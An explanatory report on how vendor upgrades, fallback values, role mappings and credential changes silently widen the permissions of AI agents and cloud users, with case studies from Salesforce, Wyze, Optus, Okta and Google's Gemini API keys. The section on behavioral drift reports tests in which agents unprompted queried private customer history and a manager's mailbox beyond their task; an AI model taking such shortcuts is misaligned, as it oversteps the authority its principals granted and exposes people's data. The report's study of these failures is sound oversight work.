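# How Platform Migrations Silently Change the Oversight Settings Around AI Agents

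## What are an AI agent's oversight settings, and how can a migration change them?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that can read data and take actions through tools, which are software functions such as a database search or a payment call. A company's oversight settings determine who may use an agent, what data and tools it can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what is logged. The company saves these settings on a vendor's platform, which changes as the vendor releases new versions, renames products and replaces one scheme of roles with another. Each such change is a migration, whether the vendor or the customer starts it. A migration can let an agent do things it could not do before, even if the administrator's screen looks the same.

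### A support agent and its settings

A hypothetical online shop has a support agent that reads customer records and can issue refunds. Real products offer the same kinds of settings as this shop uses. A role is a named set of permissions, and the shop gives its staff a "Support" role that lets them chat with the agent. An access list names the people and programs that may open a single resource, such as the customer database. The agent signs in to the payment system with a service identity, which is an account that belongs to software instead of a person. When a customer asks for a refund, an approval prompt pauses the agent and shows the planned refund to a supervisor. A log then records what happened and under whose name.

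Oversight settings depend on two checks that people often confuse, authentication and authorization. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines authentication as establishing who is making a request, and authorization as deciding whether that party may take a particular action. The support agent can pass the first check with a valid account and still have no right to refund a given order.

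Approval prompts vary widely between products. In a roadmap entry for Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, Microsoft (2026) describes a setting that makes the agent wait for a person's approval before using a given tool, for example to make a payment. The person can approve the call, approve for the session, or deny. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found large differences even between products from the same vendor. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission policy covered, and they found no way to turn the prompts off. They could not define any permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode uses.

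Settings also come in layers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: personal settings for each user, project settings that list the available tools and the commands that need approval, and organization-wide rules that no project can override. The shop's stored configuration (the settings as it saved them) is therefore spread across several places, and what happens to a refund depends on how the platform combines them.

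### Whose permissions the agent acts with

Permission to use an agent is separate from the permissions the agent acts with, and a migration can change either one alone. The shop's "Support" role determines who may open the chat window, but not whether the agent issues a refund with the employee's rights, its own rights, or those of whoever built it.

Vendors have made different choices here. Employee agents from Salesforce log in as the person they are helping, so a manager and a clerk see different records through the same agent. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* separates agents that act for a user, whose permissions must then bound the agent, from agents that a schedule or an event starts with no user involved. For Business Central, its business-management software, Microsoft documents a stricter rule, under which a task runs only with permissions that the person who scheduled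 it and the agent both hold:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

In Microsoft's worked example, the agent cannot delete customers because it lacks that permission, even though the user has it. The agent also cannot read items, because the user lacks that permission, even though the agent has it. However, if the agent stops to ask for help and a different person answers, the task continues with that person's permissions. At the shop, a trainee could start a refund task that they had no right to finish, and it could go through once a supervisor had answered a question from the agent during the task.

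In Copilot Studio, an agent can also act with the rights of a third party, the "maker" who built it. The maker can connect a tool with personal credentials, which the agent then uses for everyone who talks to it. Microsoft warns that end users might then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. By default, makers can choose either their own credentials or the end user's. If the shop's finance manager had built the support agent with the manager's own credentials, a trainee without refund rights could get a refund issued by asking the agent for one. This is an example of the confused deputy, an old security problem in which an intermediary exercises authority that the person behind the request may not have. Surapani and colleagues see this problem returning with agents.

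The identity an agent uses also affects how the audit log records its actions. For agents from Glean, a workplace-software company, the log normally records actions under the name of the person who triggered them. When an agent uses a service credential, the log records its actions under the agent's own account and lists the triggering user separately. Moving an agent from one identity to the other changes both what it can reach and what an investigator can later read in the log.

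### Effective permission as a function

A stored setting is only text until some version of the platform interprets it. Let *c* be the stored configuration and *v* the version of the platform. For every request *r* (this employee, this agent, this tool, this amount) the platform gives one of three answers:

E(c, v)(r) ∈ {deny, ask, allow}

The function E(c, v) gives the agent's effective permission, which is what the platform allows in practice. Its answer to each request is deny, ask or allow, ordered from strictest to most permissive (deny < ask < allow). A change widens the permission for a request if it moves the answer up this order and tightens it if it moves the answer down. A single upgrade can widen the permission for some requests and tighten it for others.

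When the customer edits a setting, E(c, v) becomes E(c′, v). When the vendor changes the platform and leaves the customer's settings alone, it becomes E(c, v′), and this is the vendor-side silent change at its purest: *c* is identical to the last byte and E is different. Many migrations also rewrite the settings into a new format. If *m* is the rule of translation, the result is E(m(c), v′), and the migration has preserved the customer's limits only if

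E(m(c), v′)(r) = E(c, v)(r) for every request r.

A small omission can break that. In the shop's saved settings for three tools, shown below, the approval entry for refunds is missing because nobody ever needed to fill it in.

| Tool | Stored in *c* | E(c, 1) | E(c, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer record | no approval needed | allow | allow |
| Issue refund | (nothing) | ask | allow |
| Delete customer record | blocked | deny | deny |

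When a request for an 80-euro refund arrives, the platform looks for an approval entry, finds none, and uses its fallback value, which is the value the software assumes when a setting is missing. In version 1 that value is "ask", so a supervisor sees the refund first. In version 2 it is "allow", so the platform pays the refund without review. A text comparison of the settings before and after the upgrade shows no difference. An attestation (a signed statement that can be checked later) that the settings had stayed the same would be true but would not reveal the change. To find it, the shop would need a semantic diff, which compares what two policies allow instead of how their text differs, or a test request, which is a harmless request sent to check whether the platform allows or refuses it as configured. Otherwise the only sign is that the supervisor gets fewer prompts, which could also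 mean that fewer refund requests came in.

If the shop had written "ask" explicitly, this upgrade would have changed nothing. Product documentation makes the danger harder to see by using "default" for two different things. A default value is the value a product writes into a setting when it creates the setting. That value becomes part of *c*, so changing the default later affects only new agents. A fallback value is not part of *c*, so changing it affects every existing agent that has no value for that setting.

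Products treat missing approval settings differently. According to OpenAI's documentation, its programming interface asks for approval before sharing data with a remote tool server unless the developer turns approvals off. In the approval component from LangChain, a maker of agent-building software, the agent pauses only for tools the developer has listed, so an unlisted refund tool runs without approval. A team that moved the same incomplete settings from one to the other would see the two behaviors in the table above, even though neither vendor had changed anything. A missing setting and an empty one can also have different effects. In a post titled *Response API* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that an empty list of tools exempt from approval had switched off approval requests for all tools, when the user expected it to exempt none. This is one unconfirmed report, but it is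 easy to imagine the same mistake in any software that has to interpret an empty list.

Changes of this kind can also tighten oversight. *Python* (westey-m, 2026), a code change proposed for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, concerns six tools that an agent uses to read, write and delete files. Most of them had run without approval unless the developer required it, but under the proposal all six ask for approval. A Microsoft blog post (2026) published eleven days later is consistent with the new behavior. It describes a ready-made rule that allows reading and searching without a prompt but still requires one for saving and deleting. Security engineers call this principle failing closed, which means that a system refuses or asks when it is unclear whether an action is allowed. The drawback, according to an automated review of the proposal, is that existing programs with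 no way of answering a prompt would stop running these tools.

*v* has to cover everything outside *c* that influences the answer, including tools from other companies. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which each tool publishes a description of the inputs it accepts. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studied 604 releases of 39 public tool servers. On one server, Desktop Commander, the tool that runs commands accepted a command and a time limit in version 0.1.34. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose which command interpreter would run the command. An approval given for the earlier version still applied, but a rule written for one interpreter no longer determined what could run. Of 580 updates that kept all old calls working, 412 widened some input, and at least 76 of those added or widened an input that decides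 what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. The paper also examined eight clients and scanners. Six do not ask the user again after such a widening, and the paper could not determine whether the other two do. The sample shows that such updates happen but does not estimate how common they are across all servers.

### Routes of change

The shop's refund limit could give way along at least six routes:

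- A new version uses a different fallback value where the shop stored nothing, as in the table.
- A role mapping, the rule that translates old roles into new ones, turns "Support" into a role that also includes refunds.
- The scope of a setting shrinks, so that the approval rule still covers refunds in the web chat but not in a new email channel.
- The platform stops enforcing a check, although the box for it stays ticked and the saved value is correct.
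- An old credential gains power, because the vendor lets a key that the shop created for order lookups open the refund service too.
- The shop's own staff add one reasonable exception after another until the settings no longer resemble what the security team approved.

A role mapping may be wrong even when every name stays the same. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, compared public documentation for several agent products and found that a decision to allow an action can mean quite different things. DeepSeek Harness's documentation describes approval for one particular tool call, while OpenAI's Codex can extend approval to a category of commands for a session. In Amazon's AgentCore, the decision comes from a policy, without necessarily involving a person, and in log-only mode the platform records what the policy would have decided but blocks nothing. After a change of provider, a supervisor who approves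 one 80-euro refund could therefore be permitting further refunds for the rest of the session.

A role can also gain permissions while keeping its name. From version 28.1 of Business Central, Microsoft provides a permission to create agents from extensions and includes it in the basic permission set, so most users have it by default, subject to further conditions. Administrators can restrict it. But if a company assigned the basic set to its staff years earlier, that set would presumably now include the new permission, even though the company hadn't changed the assignment.

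E(c, v) describes what the platform would allow, so when one of these routes widens E, access has become possible, but harm has not necessarily occurred. Confirming exposure requires evidence that somebody used the access. That evidence usually comes from logs, and a migration can also change the logging settings.

### Degrees of silence

A silent change is a change in effective permissions that the customer did not make, that the settings screen does not show, and that the responsible administrator received no notice of. Even a change the vendor announced can be silent for a particular customer if the announcement went somewhere that customer's administrator never looks.

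Some changes are obvious to developers. The file-tool proposal by westey-m removed an old option, so a program that still used it would stop with an error, which its developer would almost certainly notice. Other changes are public but easy to miss. Microsoft's *Python 2026 Significant Changes Guide* lists more than forty changes to the Agent Framework from the first weeks of 2026. Under one of them, if a developer has not specified whether the model may or must call tools, the framework now leaves the setting empty and the model provider's default applies. The entry shares a heading with news about support for an Amazon service, is labeled as an improvement after which "existing code continues to work", and is missing from the guide's summary table. Microsoft plans to remove the whole guide once the framework reaches version 1.0. Nothing in the entry suggests that this change widened anyone's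 permissions, but one that did could be documented in the same way.

Notices to administrators have a similar weakness. When Microsoft (2025) announced a control that blocks makers' credentials in Copilot Studio, it filed the notice under "Stay informed", rated the impact on administrators as low and asked for no action. A later notice, which the German firm itelio reposted, gives 25 August 2026 as the date of general availability and is again "for awareness". The block is off by default, so if the shop's administrator skips the notice, nothing changes there, but nobody learns how to stop a trainee from borrowing the finance manager's rights. Many administrators probably skip such messages, but nobody appears to have published a figure.

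### Configuration drift and behavioral drift

The last route on the list, the shop's own edits, is called configuration drift, the gradual departure of a system's settings from a baseline. A baseline is a saved and approved set of settings and test results used for later comparisons. Drift is not a silent change in the strict sense, since the customer made every edit, but it can be just as hard to see. *KYA* (2026) points out that monitoring tools usually track what an agent does, not how it is configured, so a one-line edit to the agent's standing instructions can change its policy without the tools recording it. Old permissions add to the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for withdrawing it or letting it expire.

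Behavioral drift happens without any change to the settings. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is enough, but without any prompting from an attacker, the agent also queries private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox because the extra material looks useful. The platform permits each step, so the agent stays within what E allows, but it goes outside B, the set of actions the task authorizes.

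To measure this, Cao and colleagues ran 13 models on 648 test tasks, each with an adequate permitted path and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. The more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, took a forbidden shortcut in 43 to 61 percent of runs. For 86 percent of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so inability to finish the job otherwise explains little of this behavior. The tasks were designed to tempt the agent, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) looked at reported failures instead and classed 56 of 695 cases as drift in behavior over repeated interaction, a slower process than overstepping within one task.

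Two similar terms are easy to confuse. The "authorization drift" of Cao and colleagues concerns an agent's behavior, while *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses "authority drift" for a change in what an agent is able or permitted to do in its deployment, which is a change in E. The two problems need different remedies, because restoring the baseline does not correct an agent that oversteps within correct settings, and a better-behaved model does not restore a missing approval prompt. They can still do more harm together. For example, if the support agent has always been a little too ready to offer refunds, a supervisor turns down the bad ones under version 1, but under version 2 the same habit costs the shop money from the first day.

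## How have upgrades and drift exposed data in cloud services?

Cloud services had trouble with permissions long before companies connected AI agents to them. These older cases show how long a widened permission can go unnoticed and how hard it can be to restore the old limits. In some, outsiders saw or took the exposed data.

### Salesforce's script of May 2019

On the evening of 16 May 2019, Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records, ran a database script that was supposed to change only the service account for its connection with Pardot, its marketing tool. The script instead changed every profile (the set of permissions for a type of user) in every customer organization that used Pardot or had ever used it. Every profile gained "Modify All" rights on all kinds of records, so a trainee could read and edit any customer record their company held.

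The most detailed timeline is *Permissiongeddon As It Happened*, a slide deck from JLL, a large property company and Salesforce customer. It puts the start of the problem at 8:45 p.m. and Salesforce's discovery of it at 4:56 the next morning, 8 hours and 11 minutes later. The times appear to be US Central, because the deck lists the first public statement by Salesforce co-founder Parker Harris at 11:40 a.m., while CRN's *Massive Salesforce Outage Resolved With Gradual Access Restoration* gives 12:40 p.m. Eastern for the same message.

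Salesforce's status posts confirm much of this but not the eight hours. Two companies that depend on Salesforce relayed the posts to their customers, and copies survive in FormAssembly's *Salesforce* (2019) and Pingoru's *ServiceMax incident* (2019). Salesforce blamed a database script that gave users "broader data access than intended", said that this affected current and former Pardot customers, and said that it had blocked access to protect them. It did not say when the script ran or when anyone noticed. The earliest post in FormAssembly's copy is from 10:33 a.m. Pacific time, more than seven and a half hours after JLL's time of discovery.

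It is also unclear who noticed first. CRN's *6Things To Know About The Latest Salesforce Outage* says Salesforce learned of the problem on Friday when customers reported that all their users could see and edit everything. Perhaps an engineer saw something overnight and the scale became clear only when customers called. JLL's users first had trouble at 10:09 a.m., five hours after the supposed discovery, so the extra rights may have lasted longer than eight hours for some customers.

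Salesforce could not immediately separate affected organizations from the others, so it blocked whole instances, the groups of servers that many customers share. Silicon UK reported that Salesforce shut down more than 100 instances, which locked out companies that had never used Pardot. A second script then removed all permissions from every profile in the affected organizations except the system administrator's. By Saturday the unaffected customers had access again, but in affected organizations only administrators could work. Reported outage lengths range from 15 hours, in TechTarget's *Salesforce outage exposes Pardot marketing automation data*, to two days and 20 minutes, which SecureWorld gives as Salesforce's official figure. The shorter figure probably covers the shutdown, and the longer one probably also includes some of the repair work.

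TechTarget explains that employees could see too much of their own company's data, but not another company's. None of these accounts identifies anyone who copied or altered records. There is no firm count of affected organizations. The Spot for Pardot's *#Permissiongeddon Next Steps*, a post on a Pardot consultancy's blog, reports only that 909 people had clicked "this issue affects me" on Salesforce's notice.

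The settings screen showed this change, so it was not strictly silent. Salesforce had rewritten the stored configuration itself, and a text comparison with the previous day's settings would have caught the difference, but someone would have had to run it during the night.

### Restoring the old permissions

The first script gave every profile full rights, and the second removed all rights from every profile except the administrator's. After either script, a sales profile and a support profile had identical rights, so restoring the original differences required an older copy of the profiles.

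Many customers had a backup of their profiles in a sandbox, a separate copy of their organization for testing. Salesforce told administrators to copy profiles back from there, but the script had also reached many sandboxes. According to iTnews' *Sloppy script sees Salesforce services shut-out*, Salesforce recommended checking whether ordinary profiles in the sandbox had full rights to read, create, edit and delete standard records. If they did, the script had altered that copy too, and administrators could not use it as a source. Customers without a clean sandbox had to rebuild their permissions by hand. JLL found that administrators could not edit permissions belonging to add-on packages. In a question-and-answer thread on Salesforce's training site, SF Admin (2019), one administrator reported that a manual repair produced only dependency errors.

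Meanwhile, Salesforce was writing a script to return all profiles to their earlier state. The script took 30 to 40 minutes per organization, and up to two hours for some. Salesforce tried it on one instance on Saturday evening, planned three smaller ones next, and by early Sunday had started it on all of them. According to The Spot for Pardot, the script was supposed to overwrite any profile that an administrator had edited. But JLL recorded that the first run skipped 11 percent of organizations because administrators had changed their profiles, as Salesforce had told them to do to repair them. A "mop up script" on Sunday afternoon still did not restore JLL's hand-edited profiles, and its staff finished repairing them at 2:40 p.m. on Monday.

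The repair also gave users on three production instances excessive rights again on Monday morning, a few hours after Salesforce had posted that the restoration had run on all production instances. Salesforce admitted this in a post preserved in the longer of Pingoru's two logs titled *ServiceMax incident* (2019). Salesforce described the affected users as "a subset of users", while JLL wrote "all users" and put the duration at four hours. JLL also lists two more affected instances on Tuesday, and reports that Salesforce then reset all five to factory permissions and searched its logs for the customers' old settings.

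Sandboxes took the longest to restore because, according to JLL, they had no backups to search. Salesforce had restored 44 of the 54 affected sandbox instances by 30 May. Five still had problems on 12 June, almost four weeks after the error, which had lasted perhaps one night.

### Wyze: a copied database

In late 2019, Wyze, which makes inexpensive home cameras, copied some of its customer data into a second database that was easier to search for business statistics. According to Wyze's *Data leak 12-26-2019* (2019), a running account on the company's forum, the copy was protected at first, but an employee using the database accidentally removed the protection on 4 December. The data was then exposed on the internet for 22 days. The main servers remained protected, so an audit of those alone would have missed the exposure.

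Outsiders found the leak. The consulting firm Twelve Security published a blog post about it on 26 December, and a reporter from IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, contacted Wyze at 9:21 a.m. IPVM published its article 14 minutes later. Wyze wrote in an update the next day that it had restricted access to the database immediately. According to its more precise original post, staff learned of the article at about 10:00, tried and failed to verify it, and tightened the permission rules at 1:29 p.m. as a precaution.

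Fortune (2019) reported that more than 2.4 million Wyze users were affected. The database held email addresses, Wi-Fi network names, camera nicknames and some access tokens for Amazon's Alexa, along with body measurements for about 140 people who were testing a new product. Wyze says it contained no passwords or video. At least one outsider evidently looked at the data, since published reports counted 24,000 users with Alexa tokens. Wyze warned customers that a third party might have their email addresses but did not establish whether anyone else had copied them. After Wyze first confirmed the exposure, a user told the company about another unprotected database.

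Wyze attributed the leak to an employee's mistake. IPVM's *Stop Blaming Your Employee, Wyze* objected, asking why one person could remove the protection without anybody checking and why a database for device statistics contained email addresses. Both objections seem fair. The second matters for any migration, because data left out of the copy cannot leak from it.

### Optus: a repair that missed one address

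The Australian telecommunications company Optus suffered the worst loss of data among these cases. Its internet-facing interface let programs request customer records, and an access control was supposed to limit which requests it answered. In September 2018 a coding error made that control ineffective, according to the court case brought by the telecoms regulator, ACMA, as reported in Light Reading's *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach*. ACMA dates the breach to 17–20 September 2022, four years later.

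iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error* describes the regulator's claim that Optus had already found the same error on its main website in August 2021 and fixed it there, but did not check a subdomain with the same code. The subdomain had been dormant since 2017, Light Reading reports, but it was still online and could still return customer records. ACMA alleges that Optus had at least three chances to spot the problem. Optus found the error on the subdomain only after the attack.

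The regulator and Optus disagree about how hard the attack was. According to Mi3, the regulator's filing calls it "a simple process of trial and error". Optus describes a determined criminal who imitated normal customer activity and rotated through tens of thousands of internet addresses to avoid detection. The company has said it will defend the case, so claims about what it knew and when remain allegations. However, it has confirmed that the attacker exploited a "historical coding error".

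An attacker took data from Optus. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, says the attacker accessed the records of millions of people, including passport and driver's licence numbers, and that some of the information later appeared on the dark web. In a separate court case, the OAIC alleges that Optus interfered with the privacy of about 9.5 million people.

### Okta: two routine releases

Okta sells services that employees use to log in to their company's applications. Two of its routine releases in July 2024 each weakened a check.

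The first is close to a pure case of E(c, v) becoming E(c, v′). Customers of the older Okta Classic product could set conditions for signing in to a particular application, such as requiring a certain network or type of device. After a release on 17 July, someone with a valid username and password could bypass those conditions by using software that Okta classed as an "unknown" device, such as a Python script. The stored conditions had not changed, but the platform no longer enforced them for these requests. Okta (2024) reported that it identified the flaw on 27 September and finished patching it on 4 October, 79 days after the release.

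The second flaw arrived six days after the first and could make the password itself irrelevant. Some customers have Okta pass login attempts to the company's own staff directory. In case the directory is unreachable, Okta stored a scrambled record of each successful login, computed roughly as

key = bcrypt(user ID + username + password)

where + means joining the texts end to end. Bcrypt is a standard function for scrambling passwords, and it ignores everything after the first 72 bytes. Okta's advisory does not spell out the consequence, but the programmer Scott worked it out. If the user ID takes up 20 characters, 52 remain for the username and password together. A username of 52 characters fills all of them, so the password starts at position 73 and has no effect on the key. Any password would then match the stored record.

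An attack also required that the user had logged in successfully before, that the company did not require a second factor such as a code from a phone, and that Okta checked the stored record first, which could happen when the directory was down. Probably few accounts met all these conditions. Okta found the flaw internally on 30 October, 99 days after the release, and replaced bcrypt the same day.

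Okta does not say in either advisory whether anyone exploited the flaw. It asks customers to search their own logs, leaving them to confirm any exposure themselves. For the long-username flaw, Okta (2024) lists usernames of "52 characters or longer" among the conditions but recommends searching for those "greater than 52 characters". An administrator who followed the second wording literally would miss a username of exactly 52 characters. For the sign-on flaw, Okta suggests comparing suspicious logins with activity before 17 July, because earlier sign-ins to the same application from the same unknown software suggest a legitimate user. Customers can make this comparison only if their logs go back far enough.

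### Why these cases give no base rate

| Change | Safeguard lost | Time until discovery | Found by | Known access to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, May 2019 | Limits on every profile | About 8 hours, on one customer's account | Salesforce or its customers | No misuse reported |
| Wyze, December 2019 | Protection of a copied database | 22 days | Outside researcher | At least one outsider |
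| Optus, September 2018 | Access control on a dormant subdomain | About 4 years | Optus, after the attack | Attacker took data |
| Okta, 17 July 2024 | Customers' sign-on conditions | 72 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Okta, 23 July 2024 | Password check for long usernames | 99 days | Okta | Not stated |

It is tempting to read this table as evidence of how often upgrades go wrong, or of how long such errors usually last. It cannot show either. Suppose companies make *n* changes of this kind, a share *p* of them widens somebody's access, and a share *s* of those widenings is both discovered and made public. The number of known cases is then about

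k ≈ n × p × s

With five known cases and 100,000 changes, the share of changes that widened access would be 0.01 percent if half of those cases became public, and 5 percent if only one in a thousand did. These estimates differ by a factor of 500, and nobody knows how many changes were made or what share of the cases became public.

*s* is probably small, because people complain when they lose access but rarely when they have too much. iTnews' *Salesforce cloud outage caused by security change* describes a later Salesforce update that instead locked legitimate users out for four hours, which customers could hardly have missed. Companies that run their own software have even less reason to publish a mistake. The analyst Ray Wang told TechTarget after the 2019 outage, "If this were to happen within your company, you would never know".

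The durations are also biased. A widening that nobody discovers has no end date and is missing from the table, so the true average could be much longer than these cases suggest. But vendors may also catch many errors within minutes and never disclose them, which would lower the true average.

A useful study would start from changes instead of incidents. It could take every release of a platform over a year, send the same test requests before and after each one, and count how many answers changed. Ameur and colleagues counted this way for tool descriptions, so their figure is a share of a known total, but a wider input does not mean that data was exposed.

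### What carries over to agents

The Salesforce script reached every current and former Pardot customer in one evening, including companies that had stopped using the product and presumably no longer followed news about it. Agent platforms also run on shared servers, so a faulty script could remove approval prompts for thousands of companies at once. Releasing a change to a few customers first would limit the damage, provided that somebody checks what those customers' users can do. A test that checked only whether users could still open their records would have missed the Salesforce fault on the night of 16 May.

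Agents could also make a short exposure more serious. The 2019 Salesforce error began in the evening in the United States, when most of the American employees who gained extra rights were presumably not at work, but a scheduled agent keeps running overnight. If its profile has just gained full rights, the agent has them too, and it might use them unprompted, as agents did in the tests by Cao and colleagues. No agents were involved in the Salesforce error, so this is a guess about how a similar error would go today.

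Undoing a change by restoring the old settings can also erase legitimate edits made since. Suppose a vendor's faulty script gives the online shop's "Support" role every permission, and an emergency script then removes them all. The shop's administrator gives support staff back the right to read customer records, but now allows only supervisors to issue refunds. Two days later the vendor restores the role to its state before the incident, and support staff can issue refunds again.

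Salesforce's first run apparently skipped every role that an administrator had edited, which protects the new rule but leaves half-finished repairs in place. A more careful script would check each permission separately, restoring the old value if the emergency script's value was still there and keeping the current value if somebody had changed it. Even that would fail for the shop, because the administrator wants the refund permission off and the emergency script also left it off, so the vendor's repair would turn it back on. To avoid this, the vendor needs a record of the administrator's decisions, including any decision to leave a permission off.

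## Can a credential gain access to AI services when nobody edits it?

Salesforce's script rewrote permissions that customers had saved, so the change appeared in their settings. Some Google API keys, however, gained access to an AI service without any change to their own settings. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. In late 2025 Truffle Security, the company behind a scanner for leaked credentials, found nearly 3,000 such keys on public web pages, and several Google customers have since reported large bills after strangers used keys like these.

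### Keys that were meant to be public

When a website shows a Google map, the visitor's browser sends an API key, which any visitor can find in the page's source code. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* recounts that Google told developers to paste the Maps key into the page. Google's security checklist for Firebase, its toolkit for building apps, also said that API keys are not secrets. The key only identified which project to bill. A project is the unit in which Google Cloud groups a customer's services and keys. A stranger who copied a Maps key could run up charges for map requests but could not use the key to access anything private.

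Gemini, Google's family of AI models, accepted the same kind of key, but there it worked more like a password. Anyone with the key could send requests to the models at the owner's expense and fetch files the owner had uploaded. Maps keys and Gemini keys both began with "AIza", so it was impossible to tell them apart just by looking at them.

What a key could open depended on two settings:

services the key opens = services enabled in the project ∩ services the key allows

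New keys from the Google Cloud console started out unrestricted, and unless the owner restricted a key, it could call every service enabled in its project, including any enabled later. Suppose the online shop put a map of its pickup points on its website in 2021, and in 2025 a developer enabled Gemini in the same project to try out an idea for the support agent. If the map's key was unrestricted, it could now call Gemini too.

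| Time | Restrictions saved on the key | Services enabled in the project | Services the key opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | none | Maps | Maps |
| 2025, after the developer's change | none | Maps, Gemini | Maps, Gemini |
| After 19 June 2026 | none | Maps, Gemini | Maps |

The last row reflects Google's later rule that Gemini rejects unrestricted keys. Only the vendor changed something in that case, so E(c, v) became E(c, v′), and access tightened. The earlier widening of access is harder to classify because the shop did change something. However, the developer changed the project, not the key, and according to Leon, Google sent no email and displayed no warning that old keys would now give access to Gemini. The person who had put the map on the website four years earlier might not have known about the experiment.

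### What the scan found

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages, and found 2,863 working Google keys that Gemini accepted. The owners included major financial institutions, security companies and recruiting firms. According to Willison's (2026) blog post *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, which has the same title as Truffle's report, the researchers checked keys by asking Gemini for its list of available models. This request shows that a key works without accessing anyone's data.

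Google was also among them. One key was in the source code of a public website for a Google product, and Leon used the Internet Archive to show that it had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Nothing on the page used AI, but the Gemini API accepted the key and returned its list of models. The key must therefore have gained access after Google published it.

The evidence for the other keys is a little weaker. The report describes them as deployed for services such as Maps, but it gives a dated history only for Google's keys. Some developers may have pasted a key into a page after enabling Gemini, which would be an ordinary leak. The scan established possible access for 2,863 keys, but it can't show how many of the projects had files stored with Gemini or whether anyone had taken them.

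The true number of exposed keys was probably higher, since Common Crawl covers only part of the web and leaves out mobile apps. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that a later scan of 250,000 apps by the mobile-security company Quokka found more than 35,000 different Google keys. Quokka did not show that all of these could access Gemini, so its count can't be added to the Common Crawl figure.

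### Bills from strangers' requests

Evidence of misuse comes mostly from customers billed for requests they had not made. The clearest account is a post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), by the owner of a website for a family tire shop in Brazil. The owner had created an unrestricted key for Maps in 2021. In late 2025, the owner used AI Studio, Google's website for building with Gemini, to make a small internal app, and accepted a prompt to enable the Gemini API. On 10 June 2026, Google charged the owner's card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending. The usual bill was about $44 a month. Later in the thread, the owner described three live-chat escalations in five days.

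Other customers' posts describe the same pattern. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* attributes the bill to a Maps key created in November 2018 for a project that never went into production, so it is unclear how a stranger got the key. *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* traces the charges to a Firebase key without restrictions. A reply from Google's side in that thread acknowledged that keys made outside AI Studio could work across services. All these customers were disputing bills, so they had a reason to blame Google, but the details they give fit the mechanism Truffle Security described.

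The larger sums often quoted are less certain. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays one developer's report, from the company's own chat group, of a $1 million bill, but doesn't explain how the attacker got the key. It also cites a loss of about $82,000 in 48 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, the victim in that case was already spending about $180 a month on Gemini and suspected that someone had stolen a Gemini key, so it may have been an ordinary key theft that didn't involve an old Maps key.

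None of these accounts mentions a stranger reading stored files, but bills are a poor way to detect this. Downloading a few documents would probably add little or nothing to a bill, while generating thousands of images adds a large charge.

### From "intended" to a bug

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behavior was intended. That was true in a narrow sense, because an unrestricted key is supposed to work for every service in its project. Owners could also restrict their keys at any time, and the console showed a warning next to unrestricted keys. But Google had told developers that they could publish these keys and had published one of its own, so it is hard to blame careless customers. The advice was unsafe for any key that gave access to private files.

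The researchers then sent Google examples from its own websites. On 2 December Google changed the report's category from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and asked for the full list of keys. Within ten days it had begun to block exposed keys from accessing Gemini. In January it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation, in which a credential or user gains rights beyond those intended. Google had not finished the underlying fix when the 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February 2026, and Truffle Security published its findings the following week.

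Blocking exposed keys one at a time did not protect everyone. The Brazilian owner's loss came about six months after Google began blocking them. From 7 May, Google also blocked unrestricted keys that had been unused for a long time, but a key that loads a map for every visitor presumably didn't count as unused. On 19 June, Gemini stopped accepting all unrestricted keys, according to Google's forum announcement. This broader protection came 210 days after the first report and nine days after the tire shop's bill.

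Google emailed customers before that deadline, but some could not work out what the message referred to. In a forum thread titled *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026"*, one customer had checked every project in the organization and found no unrestricted keys. Another user replied that any key that also worked with services other than Gemini counted as unrestricted. According to Google's documentation, however, keys with explicit restrictions would continue to work. An administrator can therefore receive a notice and still be unable to find the affected setting.

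### New keys and the September cutoff

Google's longer-term solution is a new type of key called an authorization key, or auth key. Google ties each one to a service account, its name for a service identity, so that a request runs with that account's permissions. By default, an auth key gives access only to Gemini. AI Studio has issued only auth keys since 28 May 2026. Developers can tell the two types apart because auth keys begin with "AQ." instead of "AIza".

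In *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a developer reported that Gemini's API rejected the new auth keys and asked Google to restore the old ones. According to Google's documentation, requests made with auth keys also do not appear in the usage metrics for service accounts. An administrator who relies on those metrics to monitor an agent would miss its Gemini requests, even though the agent now has its own identity.

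Google had planned to reject all standard keys (the older type), even restricted ones, in September 2026. DoiT's *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here*, a consultancy's guide, told customers that restricting a key would only keep it working until then. Google apparently did not carry out the cutoff as announced. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, shows that Google kept the deadline when it revised the page on 16 September but had removed the notice by 26 September. The log gives no reason. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a security company's guide updated on 29 November, summarizes Google's documentation and mentions the ban on unrestricted keys but no general cutoff.

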